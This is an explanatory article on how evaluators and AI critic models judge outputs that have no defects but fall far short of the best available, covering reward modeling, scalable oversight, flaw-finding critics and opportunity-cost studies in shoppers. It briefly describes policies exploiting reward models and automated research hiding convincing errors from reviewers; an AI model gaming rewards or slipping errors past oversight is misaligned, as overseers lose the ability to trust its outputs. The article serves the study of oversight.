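# Outputs without defects that are far from the best available, and how evaluators can judge opportunity cost

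## Sound outputs that fall far short of the best available

An AI system's output is sound when a reviewer can find no errors or unmet requirements in it. A sound plan, answer or computer program can still be worth a fraction of what the same system, or someone else, could have produced with the same time and money. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

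The gap matters in AI because developers also use evaluations to train models, so whatever evaluators reward becomes more common in later outputs. Much of the research on helping evaluators keep up with stronger models has aimed at helping them find mistakes, but looking for mistakes won't reveal that a far better output was possible.

### Training on evaluations

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system so that it collects more reward next time. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. Holding the room at 68.5 degrees earns as much reward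 as holding it at 70, so training does not move the thermostat from 68.5 toward 70.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for a prompt. The reward signal is usually a single number for the whole output. Sometimes a program supplies the number, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem, or another model grades the output against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. Often the number comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's judgments (typically choices between two outputs) to predict how much people would like a new output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general approach to making AI systems do what their users intend, in which a reward model learns the user's goals from feedback and reinforcement learning trains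 the system to achieve them.

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it hard enough will find outputs that score well and are bad. Lambert mentions easily followed mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers, and text that repeats itself. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

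$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $r$ the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the new policy and the starting model give every output the same probability, and it becomes large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the starting model almost never produced. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Most training on human feedback still included this term in 2026, but several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, were trained without it. Their training runs were longer, and their rewards were harder to exploit.

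Training of this kind depends on differences in reward. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or fails on every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward and the algorithm has no direction in which to change the policy. Developers therefore often filter the problems beforehand and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Rewards based only on defects also produce ties, because the evaluator gives two defect-free outputs the same mark even when they differ enormously in value.

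### Help for the evaluator

All of this assumes that somebody can tell good outputs from bad ones. Leike and colleagues list reasons why a person might be unable to. The material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a folded protein, or its effects may be delayed, like those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes the harder case in which the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises.

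Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling as the answer. Developers first train an agent, $A_1$, on a task whose results people can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people judge the results of a harder task, and their assisted judgments train the reward model for the next agent, $A_2$. $A_2$ helps people evaluate $A_3$, and so on. An agent can help by, for example, summarizing a large amount of data or solving a sub-problem that the user has separated out. The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than producing the result, and on each assistant's job being simpler and narrower than the job whose results it helps to judge.

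One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take far too much work, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and comment on the flow of the prose. Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant checks whether the agent ran the experiments correctly, whether the text matches the results, and whether the paper is clear, novel and interesting.

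A critic is perhaps the most obvious assistant to build. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques that point out flaws in answers, and these critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They used "critiqueability" for the simpler question of whether an answer has any flaw, and "refinement" for repairing a flaw in light of a critique. However, critics sometimes invent problems.

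The assistants in recursive reward modeling can do more than look for flaws. The research example already includes judgments of worth, such as "novel" and "interesting". Leike and colleagues also warned that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested having one agent propose how to break the evaluation into parts and another criticize the proposal for its omissions. That could work for opportunity cost too, provided that a person or an agent thinks to include the question of whether there was a much better option.

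Eight years later, researchers are cautious about the scheme. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says it is too early to rank recursive reward modeling against its main rivals for agents in real use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that it will work for the harder parts of research. Existing protocols split an evaluation into pieces and assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but in research, experts will still disagree about some of the pieces.

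### Two research plans

A defect is an identifiable error, or a failure to meet a stated requirement, that a reviewer can point to in the output itself. A comparison set is the collection of alternatives that were available and against which an evaluator judges the output. Regret measures the shortfall:

$$\text{regret} = (\text{value of the best available alternative}) - (\text{value of the output})$$

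The output itself counts as a member of the set, so the best option has a regret of zero. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, study the same quantity, which they call "simple regret". A forecaster tries out several options whose average payoffs are unknown and then recommends one. The regret is the average payoff of the best option minus that of the recommended one. They give the example of a cosmetics firm that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one of them. Only the quality of the cream it sells matters, so poor formulas tried during testing don't add to the regret. They prefer this measure to judging the recommendation right or wrong, which would treat one that is nearly as good as the best like any other miss.

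Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two research plans that cost the same. Plan A contains no errors and has an expected value of 10 units. Plan B has two repairable defects, say a statistical test that does not suit the data and a control group that is too small. Its expected value is 40 units even if nobody fixes the defects.

| | Defects | Expected value | Opportunity cost of choosing it | Regret |
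|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Plan B | 2 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

A reviewer who counts defects prefers Plan A. The laboratory then gets 10 instead of 40, so its regret is 30. Plan B's author could easily fix all of its defects in a few days using the reviewer's comments. Similar comments could not raise Plan A to 40, because it has no defects to fix.

The values are expected values, meaning averages of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and regret here is measured at the time of the choice. Plan B might have a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 400 and otherwise be worth nothing. Nine times out of ten, the laboratory would then wish it had picked Plan A, but Plan B would still have been the better choice. The example also gives two numbers that no reviewer ever has. Estimating them is most of the difficulty in practice, but even a reviewer who had them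 couldn't use them if the review form covered only errors.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how to train language models to write research plans, using goals and grading rubrics that other models extract from scientific papers. Grading happens before anyone runs an experiment, so the evaluator has only the plan to judge.

Plan A is easy to confuse with a plan that has a hidden error or one that lacks a required part. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about hidden errors. They expect automated research to contain systematic mistakes that look convincing, mostly of the kinds that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and they cite compelling but false mathematical proofs as a current example. In an example of a missing part from Saunders and colleagues, a model asked to summarize a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the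 kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. This omission is a defect because the task called for the setting, and a critic can say which part of it is missing.

These cases differ in what a reviewer with unlimited skill at finding faults would catch. The reviewer would catch the false step in the proof and notice the missing video game, but would find no fault in Plan A, because everything the task demanded is there and correct. Bowkis and colleagues come closer to a case like Plan A in a footnote, where they count steering a body of research, including judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the tasks that people supervise badly.

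Wording the task better would help, but a reviewer still could not find the problem by reading Plan A alone. If the laboratory had asked for the most valuable plan available, Plan A would fail a stated requirement, and its low value would be a defect. To establish that, the reviewer would have to compare Plan A with Plan B, or at least have a fair idea of what plans like Plan B are worth. The new wording would require this comparison without explaining how to make it.

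### What counts as available

Plan A's regret of 30 depends on which alternatives it is compared with, and someone has to choose them. If Plan B cost twice as much and the laboratory could not afford it, Plan B would drop out of the comparison and Plan A's regret would fall to zero, even though Plan A had not changed. Time also limits the alternatives, since a plan that needs another month of thought is not available to a laboratory that must decide on Friday. Looking for alternatives also takes effort that could have gone into the work itself, so a team that stops looking early may be acting sensibly.

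Evaluators still have to choose whose alternatives to count. Chen et al. (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, report an older finding that GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as solutions written by people. They add that several code generation systems accept a program once it passes its tests, so nobody measures how fast the accepted programs run. A slow program that passes is a small-scale version of Plan A, as long as the task did not mention speed. Its regret is large if the comparison set includes programs written by people, but could be much smaller if the set includes only other programs that GPT-4 would have written.

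*SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to make existing software faster or lighter on memory, gives an idea of how much improvement a working change can miss. Its reference solutions produce reliable, measurable gains in speed on 93.1% of the tasks. With the most helpful form of context, the share of changes that left the software working correctly ranged from 18.6% to 79.4%, depending on the model. Gains in speed were rare and mostly small, however, and GPT-5.2's changes slowed programs down more often than they sped them up. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A change that improves nothing misses a stated requirement here, because the task is to improve performance, but it would pass an ordinary code review, where the tests check only that the program still works.

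The reference solutions show that faster programs existed, but not whether the models under test could have written them. If a model would have written the faster program given more attempts, then sampling more outputs and choosing well among them recovers the loss, and a reward that favours the faster program can make it more common. If the model would never have written it, choosing among its outputs won't help, and the comparison measures how far the model's ability falls short of that of whoever wrote the reference solution.

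## What a flaw-finding critique reports, and what it leaves out

The usual automated critic receives a task and one output, and looks for flaws in that output. It has no other outputs to compare it with, so it would give Plan A full marks. This design goes back to the critics that Saunders and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2022. Critics have since become much better at finding errors and need far less human help, but they still mostly receive just a task and one output.

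### From an output to a verdict

A model produces an output, and a critic writes comments that each name a defect in it. Someone checks whether each comment is valid and rates how severe the defect is. An evaluator then turns the valid comments into a score or a decision to accept or reject the output.

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) define critique ability as the capacity to identify flaws in responses, and their benchmark labels each response correct or incorrect. In one example, razors cost $4 for a pack of four, the second pack is free, and the customer has a $2 coupon. A model calculates that each razor in two packs costs 75 cents. The critic notices that the model charged for the free pack, works out a price of 25 cents, and marks the answer incorrect.

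Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries, which can be flawed in more ways than the answer to an arithmetic problem can. Labelers contracted by OpenAI read stories, Wikipedia entries and news articles and wrote questions about them. A model answered each question in a paragraph or less. Labelers then criticized the answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate their critiques.

The instructions asked labelers for specific critiques, each about one problem, and told them to avoid broad remarks like "This answer could be better". Labelers categorized each critique as coverage (the summary leaves out relevant information), accuracy, coherence or other. They also rated its severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. For the validity check, they judged whether the model's critiques pointed out real shortcomings.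 The model also learned to predict this judgment, which the researchers called "helpfulness".

The rule against broad remarks makes sense because nobody can check or act on "this could be better", but it also excluded the only true complaint about an answer like Plan A. The rating form had a similar effect. Labelers rated answers from 1 to 7 and had to give at least one critique for any rating below 7. A labeler who thought a summary was mediocre but couldn't find a fault in it had to give it a 7 or come up with a fault. Labelers also ranked the answers to each question, so the ranking could still record a preference between two faultless summaries.

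### What critiques added in 2022

The main experiment tested whether the model's critiques helped people find flaws. Labelers saw a passage, a question and a summary, and wrote as many critiques as they could. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a labeler answering honestly, or from the same labeler planting a hard-to-notice flaw.

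Assisted labelers found about 50% more critiques. On the model's own summaries, labelers working alone found something to criticize 54% of the time and rated the summaries 5.6 on average. With assistance, they found something 78% of the time, and the average rating fell to 4.9. The summaries were no worse, but labelers had noticed more flaws, or at least accepted more complaints.

The planted flaws helped the researchers tell these two explanations apart. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with assistance, so the extra critiques included real discoveries. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid. Assistance therefore didn't noticeably raise the share of invalid critiques, which was more than a quarter either way. Most of the extra critiques were minor, with smaller increases in major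 and critical ones.

Labelers found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the answers from the weakest models, but in over 30% of those from the strongest. Some of these answers surely had flaws that the labelers missed, since they found many more when they had assistance. Even so, as models improve, evaluators who rely on critiques will see more and more answers that they can't tell apart.

### Later critics

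Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning on contractors' ratings of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

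The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it named a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered their rating. Second raters who looked at "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Many answers rated flawless clearly have flaws, which is a strong reason to want better critics. But CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

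CriticGPT attaches every comment to a passage quoted from the answer. This works for a bug in one line of code. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to localize, a case they did not study. Plan A's shortfall is even harder to localize, because no passage in the plan contains it.

Other researchers have automated the validity check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes training a strong model on critiques by a weaker one. The strong model revises its answer using each critique, and the method keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The correctness test is pass-fail, so a critique that turned a correct but mediocre answer into an excellent one would score no higher on it than one that left the answer correct but mediocre.

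*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) took people out of the process almost entirely. Its verifier, a model trained to check mathematical proofs, lists the problems it finds and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed proof. A verifier rewarded only for accurate scores could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems, so the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check that the problems exist and justify the score.

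To label a new proof, they run the verifier many times and use the meta-verifier to check its complaints. If no run produces a valid complaint, the proof gets a 1. This procedure completely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The best human score was 90.

This works for proofs because the task asks for a complete and rigorous argument. If a laboratory labeled research plans the same way, Plan A would get a 1 no matter how many times the verifier ran.

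### Telling that an answer is worse and saying why

A critic may recognize a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by choosing between two answers a model had written to the same question. In one method, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder critique. They compared the two methods' choices with each other and with unselected answers.

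If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model can tell good answers from bad ones in ways that its critiques don't convey. The researchers called this difference the gap between discriminating and critiquing. They found a gap on summaries, which was about the same size for small and large models, and another on a logic puzzle. On addition and reading comprehension, the second method picked better answers. But on those two tasks a program that knew the right answers checked the critiques, which probably gave that method extra help.

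Both methods usually beat using an unselected answer. So the model could improve on its own first attempts by judging them, even when its critiques included only part of what it could detect.

The researchers suggest that the gap on summaries might exist because the model recognized a labeler's writing style and guessed that this labeler's answers tended to have problems, rather than because it had a hidden understanding of the flaws. Still, they list as a limitation that their approach depends on someone being able to put the problem into words. *FindTheFlaws*, a preprint by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), gives an example where this might not be possible. An AI system has to persuade a judge about which word is most likely to come next in a document. It may favor one word because of many statistical patterns that it can't spell out, while a less likely word may be easier to defend.

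Most earlier experiments on oversight recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict, because expert descriptions of errors in long solutions are expensive to collect. In the final version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) present five datasets with such descriptions, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They scored models separately on recognizing that a solution was flawed and on naming the error the experts had identified. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at recognizing flawed solutions, but worse at naming the error.

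The best model identified the error in 80.4% of the flawed medical solutions, against 34.4% for a single human clinician. Errors were much harder to identify in arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. When these arguments were about whether a program was correct, the best model identified the faulty reasoning 40.1% of the time and the human experts 26.4%. The experts often disagreed about what was wrong, so the answer key may account for part of the difficulty.

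*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the rate fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis. Across all the models tested, this requirement lowered the rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

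It seems possible to narrow the gap at least partly. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics in two stages to assess answers accurately and give helpful feedback. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models can reliably find errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts. About 85% of the errors they detected matched the annotations, although another model wrote them.

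Closing the gap completely would not help with Plan A, which has no flaw to name. Someone who knows both plans can easily explain that Plan A is the worse choice because Plan B is worth four times as much, but practice at describing flaws in Plan A will not reveal Plan B's value.

### The same report in two worlds

The problem applies to any critic whose report depends only on the task and the output. This includes the critics that Saunders and colleagues trained, which were given a question, an answer and sometimes a critique of that answer, but never a second answer.

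In two hypothetical worlds, a laboratory sends the critic the same request and the same plan, Plan A, which is worth 10. In World 1, the only rival plan is worth 8. In World 2, the laboratory could choose Plan B, which is worth 40.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Plan A | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the only rival | 8 | 40 |
| Critic's report on Plan A | no defects | no defects |
| Regret from choosing Plan A | 0 | 30 |

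The critic has the same information in both worlds, so it returns the same report. Yet the regret is $\max(10, 8) - 10 = 0$ in World 1 and $\max(10, 40) - 10 = 30$ in World 2. No rule for turning reports into estimates of regret can be right in both. If the rule gives the estimate $e$, its errors in the two worlds satisfy

$$|e - 0| + |e - 30| \geq 30$$

and at least one of them must be 15 or more. Guessing 15 every time limits the error to 15, but the guess is then wrong in both worlds. If the rival in World 2 is worth $10 + d$ instead of 40, the same reasoning gives an error of at least $d/2$ in one of the worlds. Without some limit on how good the alternatives might be, there is no limit on how far off the estimate can be.

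Even a critic that knew Plan A was worth exactly 10 couldn't tell a regret of 0 from a regret of 30. Randomizing its reports wouldn't help, because it would give each report with the same probability in both worlds, so its average errors in the two worlds would still add up to at least 30.

A critic can, however, learn what is typical. Suppose nine out of ten laboratories that send this request have something like Plan B available, and the rest are in World 1. A well-trained critic could then report an expected regret of 27, which is nine-tenths of 30. That estimate would be right on average and would help a laboratory decide whether to look for alternatives. But it would be 27 too high for the laboratories in World 1, and the critic couldn't tell which ones those were.

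The argument doesn't cover a critic that can look beyond the request, for instance at the laboratory's budget and its other proposals, because that critic has different information in the two worlds and can write different reports. It also doesn't cover tasks whose description determines the best option. For example, a list of cities and the distances between them determines the shortest round trip, so two worlds with the same list have the same best route. A critic would still have to find that route, but it would need no information beyond the list.

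Showing the critic Plan B is not enough if the verdict still depends only on flaws. If the laboratory kept the plan with the milder critique, as in Saunders and colleagues' second method for picking answers, it would still keep Plan A.

### Critics do notice omissions

Critics can report what an output leaves out when they have the source to compare it with. Most of the critiques that the model wrote for labelers in 2022 concerned coverage, and the critics could find the missing information in the passage being summarized. When the researchers asked labelers to support their critiques with quotations, a coverage critique required a quotation from the passage, while an accuracy critique required one from the summary.

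Models are much worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong, even when they have a source to check against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check medical notes against consultation transcripts. They took accurate notes, either removed one fact or added or altered one, and tested whether a model scored the damaged note below the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the models succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 50% to 63% when they had removed one.

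Rewording the question and taking votes among several answers helped little. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, which turns a search for gaps into a series of yes-or-no questions. Even so, the better of two versions flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This difficulty with omissions may be specific to models, because physicians in an earlier experiment cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

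*AbsenceBench* (2025) points to a possible cause. Models were bad at detecting omitted text, but did substantially better when the researchers put a placeholder where the text had been. The attention mechanism, which lets a language model relate parts of a text to each other, may work poorly on gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Placeholders are of little use in practice, since anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

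The closest parallel for opportunity cost comes from a study of answer keys, *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, in which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. The models noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting the false alarms that the models raised about error-free lists, the ratio was closer to three to one. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry by looking at it, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to think of it, which the list's author failed to do.

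Chen and colleagues had more success when they already had an example of a correct answer. Models had written sets of tests for computer programs, and many of these sets rejected programs that worked. The researchers discarded every set that rejected one known-correct program. This cut the rate of false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the sets. One correct program was enough to expose most of the faulty sets, just as knowing Plan B is enough to expose the loss from choosing Plan A.

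Checking the laboratory's requirements one at a time, as the medical checkers did with their facts, would not reveal that better plans than Plan A were available, because Plan A meets every requirement. The critic would need the comparison set, which lists the other available plans and their values. The laboratory could require every plan to discuss its alternatives, and the critic would notice if that discussion were missing. But Plan A's author could meet this requirement by discussing only the rival worth 8.

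### A claim that something better exists

A critic could also skip the flaws and report only that a better option exists. This is true in World 2 but false in World 1, and a critic that sees only the request and Plan A can't tell which world it is in. If it adds the remark to every review, readers can't use it to judge whether a better option exists.

A critic can support the claim by describing an alternative. If it describes Plan B, the laboratory can ask whether it could carry out the plan and what the result would be worth. If the laboratory decides that Plan B is worth at least 30, the regret from choosing Plan A is at least 20, whatever other plans might exist. An imaginative critic might suggest Plan B unprompted in both worlds. Its report would be the same in each, but in World 1 the laboratory would reply that it lacks the equipment. The validity check can tell the worlds apart because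 the person doing it knows what the laboratory can do.

The laboratory can also use an upper limit on what any available plan could be worth. If no plan could be worth more than 12, Plan A is at most 2 below the best one, and there is little point in searching further. The limit has to hold for every available plan, including those nobody has thought of.

Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people compare answers. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been due to chance. Assistance also sped up the comparisons. Measuring the effect took a lot of labeling, so the researchers dropped the idea and had labelers look for flaws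 instead. This is weak evidence against helping people compare, because the model critiques came from early models and labelers could judge the summaries fairly well without help.

In an appendix, the researchers draw a distinction close to the one between defects and opportunity cost. Training on people's evaluations encourages a model to give outputs in which people find no flaws. Under an alternative they call iterative refinement, people edit the outputs, which encourages the model to give outputs that people find no way to improve. This standard is tougher because each edited version is an alternative to compare with the original.

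Plan A meets the first standard. Whether it meets the second depends on how much the editor is willing to change. Adjusting the sample size and tidying the wording would gain nothing, while replacing the plan with Plan B would gain 30. In the 2022 data, labelers wrote each refinement to address a particular critique, so most edits probably stayed close to the original, although labelers could mark a very poor answer for complete rewriting. Severity ratings have a similar limit because they reflect how much a defect harms the output, which amounts to comparing the output with a repaired version of itself.

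Refinement also requires an editor who can write the better version. The researchers expected the method to become less useful as models grew more powerful, and their reason came from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check.

A model can also do the editing, and it doesn't need to find a flaw first. The researchers had models rewrite their own answers, sometimes after a critique and sometimes with only an instruction to improve the answer. Large models improved their answers both ways. Producing eight rewrites without a critique and keeping the best may even have worked better than using critiques. But the model picked the rewrite it estimated was least likely to contain a flaw, so a flawless rewrite worth 40 would have had no advantage over a flawless one worth 10.

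## How human evaluators miss an alternative they are not shown

Unlike a critic that knows only the request and the plan, a person reviewing Plan A usually knows something about other uses for the time and money, and could compare the plan with those alternatives from memory. Experiments on shoppers suggest that people often don't make this comparison, even when the alternatives are familiar.

### What else the money could buy

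*Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, 2009) describes a customer who spent nearly an hour unable to choose between a $1,000 Pioneer stereo and a $700 Sony. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs. Moments later, the customer took the Sony to the cash register. He could have worked out the $300 difference himself, but he hadn't thought about what to do with it.

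The researchers then tested whether similar reminders change other people's choices. They asked 150 students to imagine finding a DVD they had long wanted, on sale for $14.99. Some students chose between buying it and not buying it. For the others, the second option was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. In the first group, 75% were willing to buy the DVD, compared with 55% in the second. Anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money, so the reminder should have made no difference to students who had already considered other uses for it.

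In other experiments, people chose between a cheaper product and a more expensive one. The reminder was usually a phrase such as "leaving you $100 in cash" in the cheaper product's description. In the cell phone experiment, students instead first took part in what looked like a separate study, where they listed things they would like to buy for about $20.

| Products | Chose the cheaper one without a reminder | Chose the cheaper one with a reminder |
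|---|---|---|
| iPods at $399 and $299 (buyers only) | 37% | 73% |
| Stereos at $1,000 and $700 | 59% | 82% |
| Mugs at $10 and $3.99, bought with real money | 40% | 60% |
| Cell phones $20 apart | 30% | 47% |

Frederick and colleagues explain these results by saying that considering an opportunity cost takes effort. The shop displays a product and its price, but buyers have to think for themselves of what they would give up by buying it. People tend to judge by the information in front of them, although they can see that an alternative matters once somebody mentions it.

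Making the price difference more noticeable did not have the same effect. When the description of the more expensive stereo began with "Spend $300 more", 51% of students chose the cheaper one, not significantly different from the 59% who chose it without any cue.

The reminder still made a difference when students thought carefully about their options. In another stereo experiment, half of the students first listed every advantage and disadvantage of each option. The reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 70% to 86% in this group, and from 66% to 87% among students who simply chose. Other things to buy appeared in only 13% of the lists written without the reminder, compared with 30% of those written with it. Evaluators do much the same exercise when they list an output's strengths and weaknesses.

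Even when these students could compare two stereos, they rarely thought of anything outside the pair. An evaluator who compares two research plans might likewise pick the better one without asking whether the laboratory should fund either.

Self-described tightwads seem to need less reminding than self-described spendthrifts. The reminder raised the cheaper stereo's share from 41% to 87% among spendthrifts and from 65% to 80% among tightwads, and the increase among tightwads could have been due to chance. The researchers also expect people on low or fixed incomes to be more aware of opportunity costs, because each purchase clearly rules out another. But nobody can consider every alternative. When a friend asked the stereo customer whether a $3 truffle had been worth the money, the customer thought of six Snickers bars, a better glass of wine and saving toward a bigger apartment, then admitted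 that he didn't know.

### A smaller effect than the first experiments suggested

*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with 14,005 observations in total. Besides shopping, the experiments covered charitable giving, health policy, criminal punishment and the use of time. The reminder shifted choices by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the 2009 experiments.

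The reminder made the odds of choosing the option it favored 1.48 times as high. An effect of that size would lower the share of students buying the DVD from 75% to about 67%, rather than to 55%.

Two statistical tests showed signs of publication bias. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as you would expect if researchers left small experiments with weak or contrary results unpublished. When Maguire and colleagues removed the 2009 experiments, the tests no longer showed significant bias and the average effect fell to 0.16. That was still statistically significant, so the effect is probably real but small.

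These figures measure how strongly people respond to a reminder, which may be much less than what they lose by neglecting alternatives. A shopper who reads "for other purchases" may still not think of a good one. In another study by Frederick and colleagues, the reminder was much less effective when it suggested an unattractive use for the $300, a weekend in Des Moines.

### Judging options singly or side by side

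Showing people an alternative is a more direct way to help them consider it. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see several options together and compare them, from separate evaluation, in which they see and judge each option alone.

Hsee (1998) found that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they see options separately or together. In one experiment with two sets of dinnerware, one set had 24 intact pieces and the other had 40 pieces, nine of them broken, according to a summary of the *less is better effect* on BehavioralEconomics.com. The larger set therefore had 31 intact pieces, including the same 24 as the smaller set. People who saw only one set would pay more if it was the smaller one, while people who saw both would pay more for the larger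 one. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations* (2023) reports a mostly successful replication of Hsee's work.

Hsee's explanation is that people who judge an option alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if something else matters more. A broken plate is obviously bad, but it is hard to tell whether 24 pieces is a lot without seeing another set. Likewise, a reviewer who sees only one research plan can recognize an unsuitable statistical test but may not know whether a value of 10 is high or low. Like the larger dinner set, Plan B has defects but is still the better choice.

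Seeing two options together can also change how attractive both look. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc in which products better than a natural reference point looked more attractive when people saw them separately, while products below the reference point looked more attractive when people saw them together. A rating from a side-by-side comparison may therefore not mean the same thing as a rating of one output alone.

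### The air conditioner with one hose

In these experiments, the researchers knew which alternative people were overlooking. Outside the laboratory, someone first has to establish that a much better alternative exists. This can be hard, as a dispute among AI alignment researchers about portable air conditioners shows.

John Wentworth looked up the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon. It had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars and only one hose. A one-hose unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. On a hot day, warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air that has left. A two-hose unit avoids this problem by using outdoor air to carry the heat away.

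Wentworth (2022), in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, argued that buyers of a single-hose air conditioner feel the cool air in front of it but don't realize that it also draws warm air in elsewhere. None of the reviews Wentworth saw mentioned this problem. The air conditioner does cool the room, so a buyer who asks only whether it works will be satisfied. Wentworth thought that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood how much better it would be.

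Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, replied that a one-hose unit was only about 25% to 30% less efficient. Official ratings probably included this loss already, and many buyers would accept it for the convenience of a single hose. Christiano's estimate used a simple formula:

$$\text{fraction of cooling lost} = \frac{T_{\text{outdoor}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}$$

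The numerator represents the heat that outdoor air brings in as it replaces each unit of exhaust air, and the denominator represents the heat that the exhaust air carries out. At 90°F outdoors, 80°F indoors and 130°F at the exhaust, the loss is (90 − 80)/(130 − 80), or 20%. Christiano thought the true figure might be somewhat higher.

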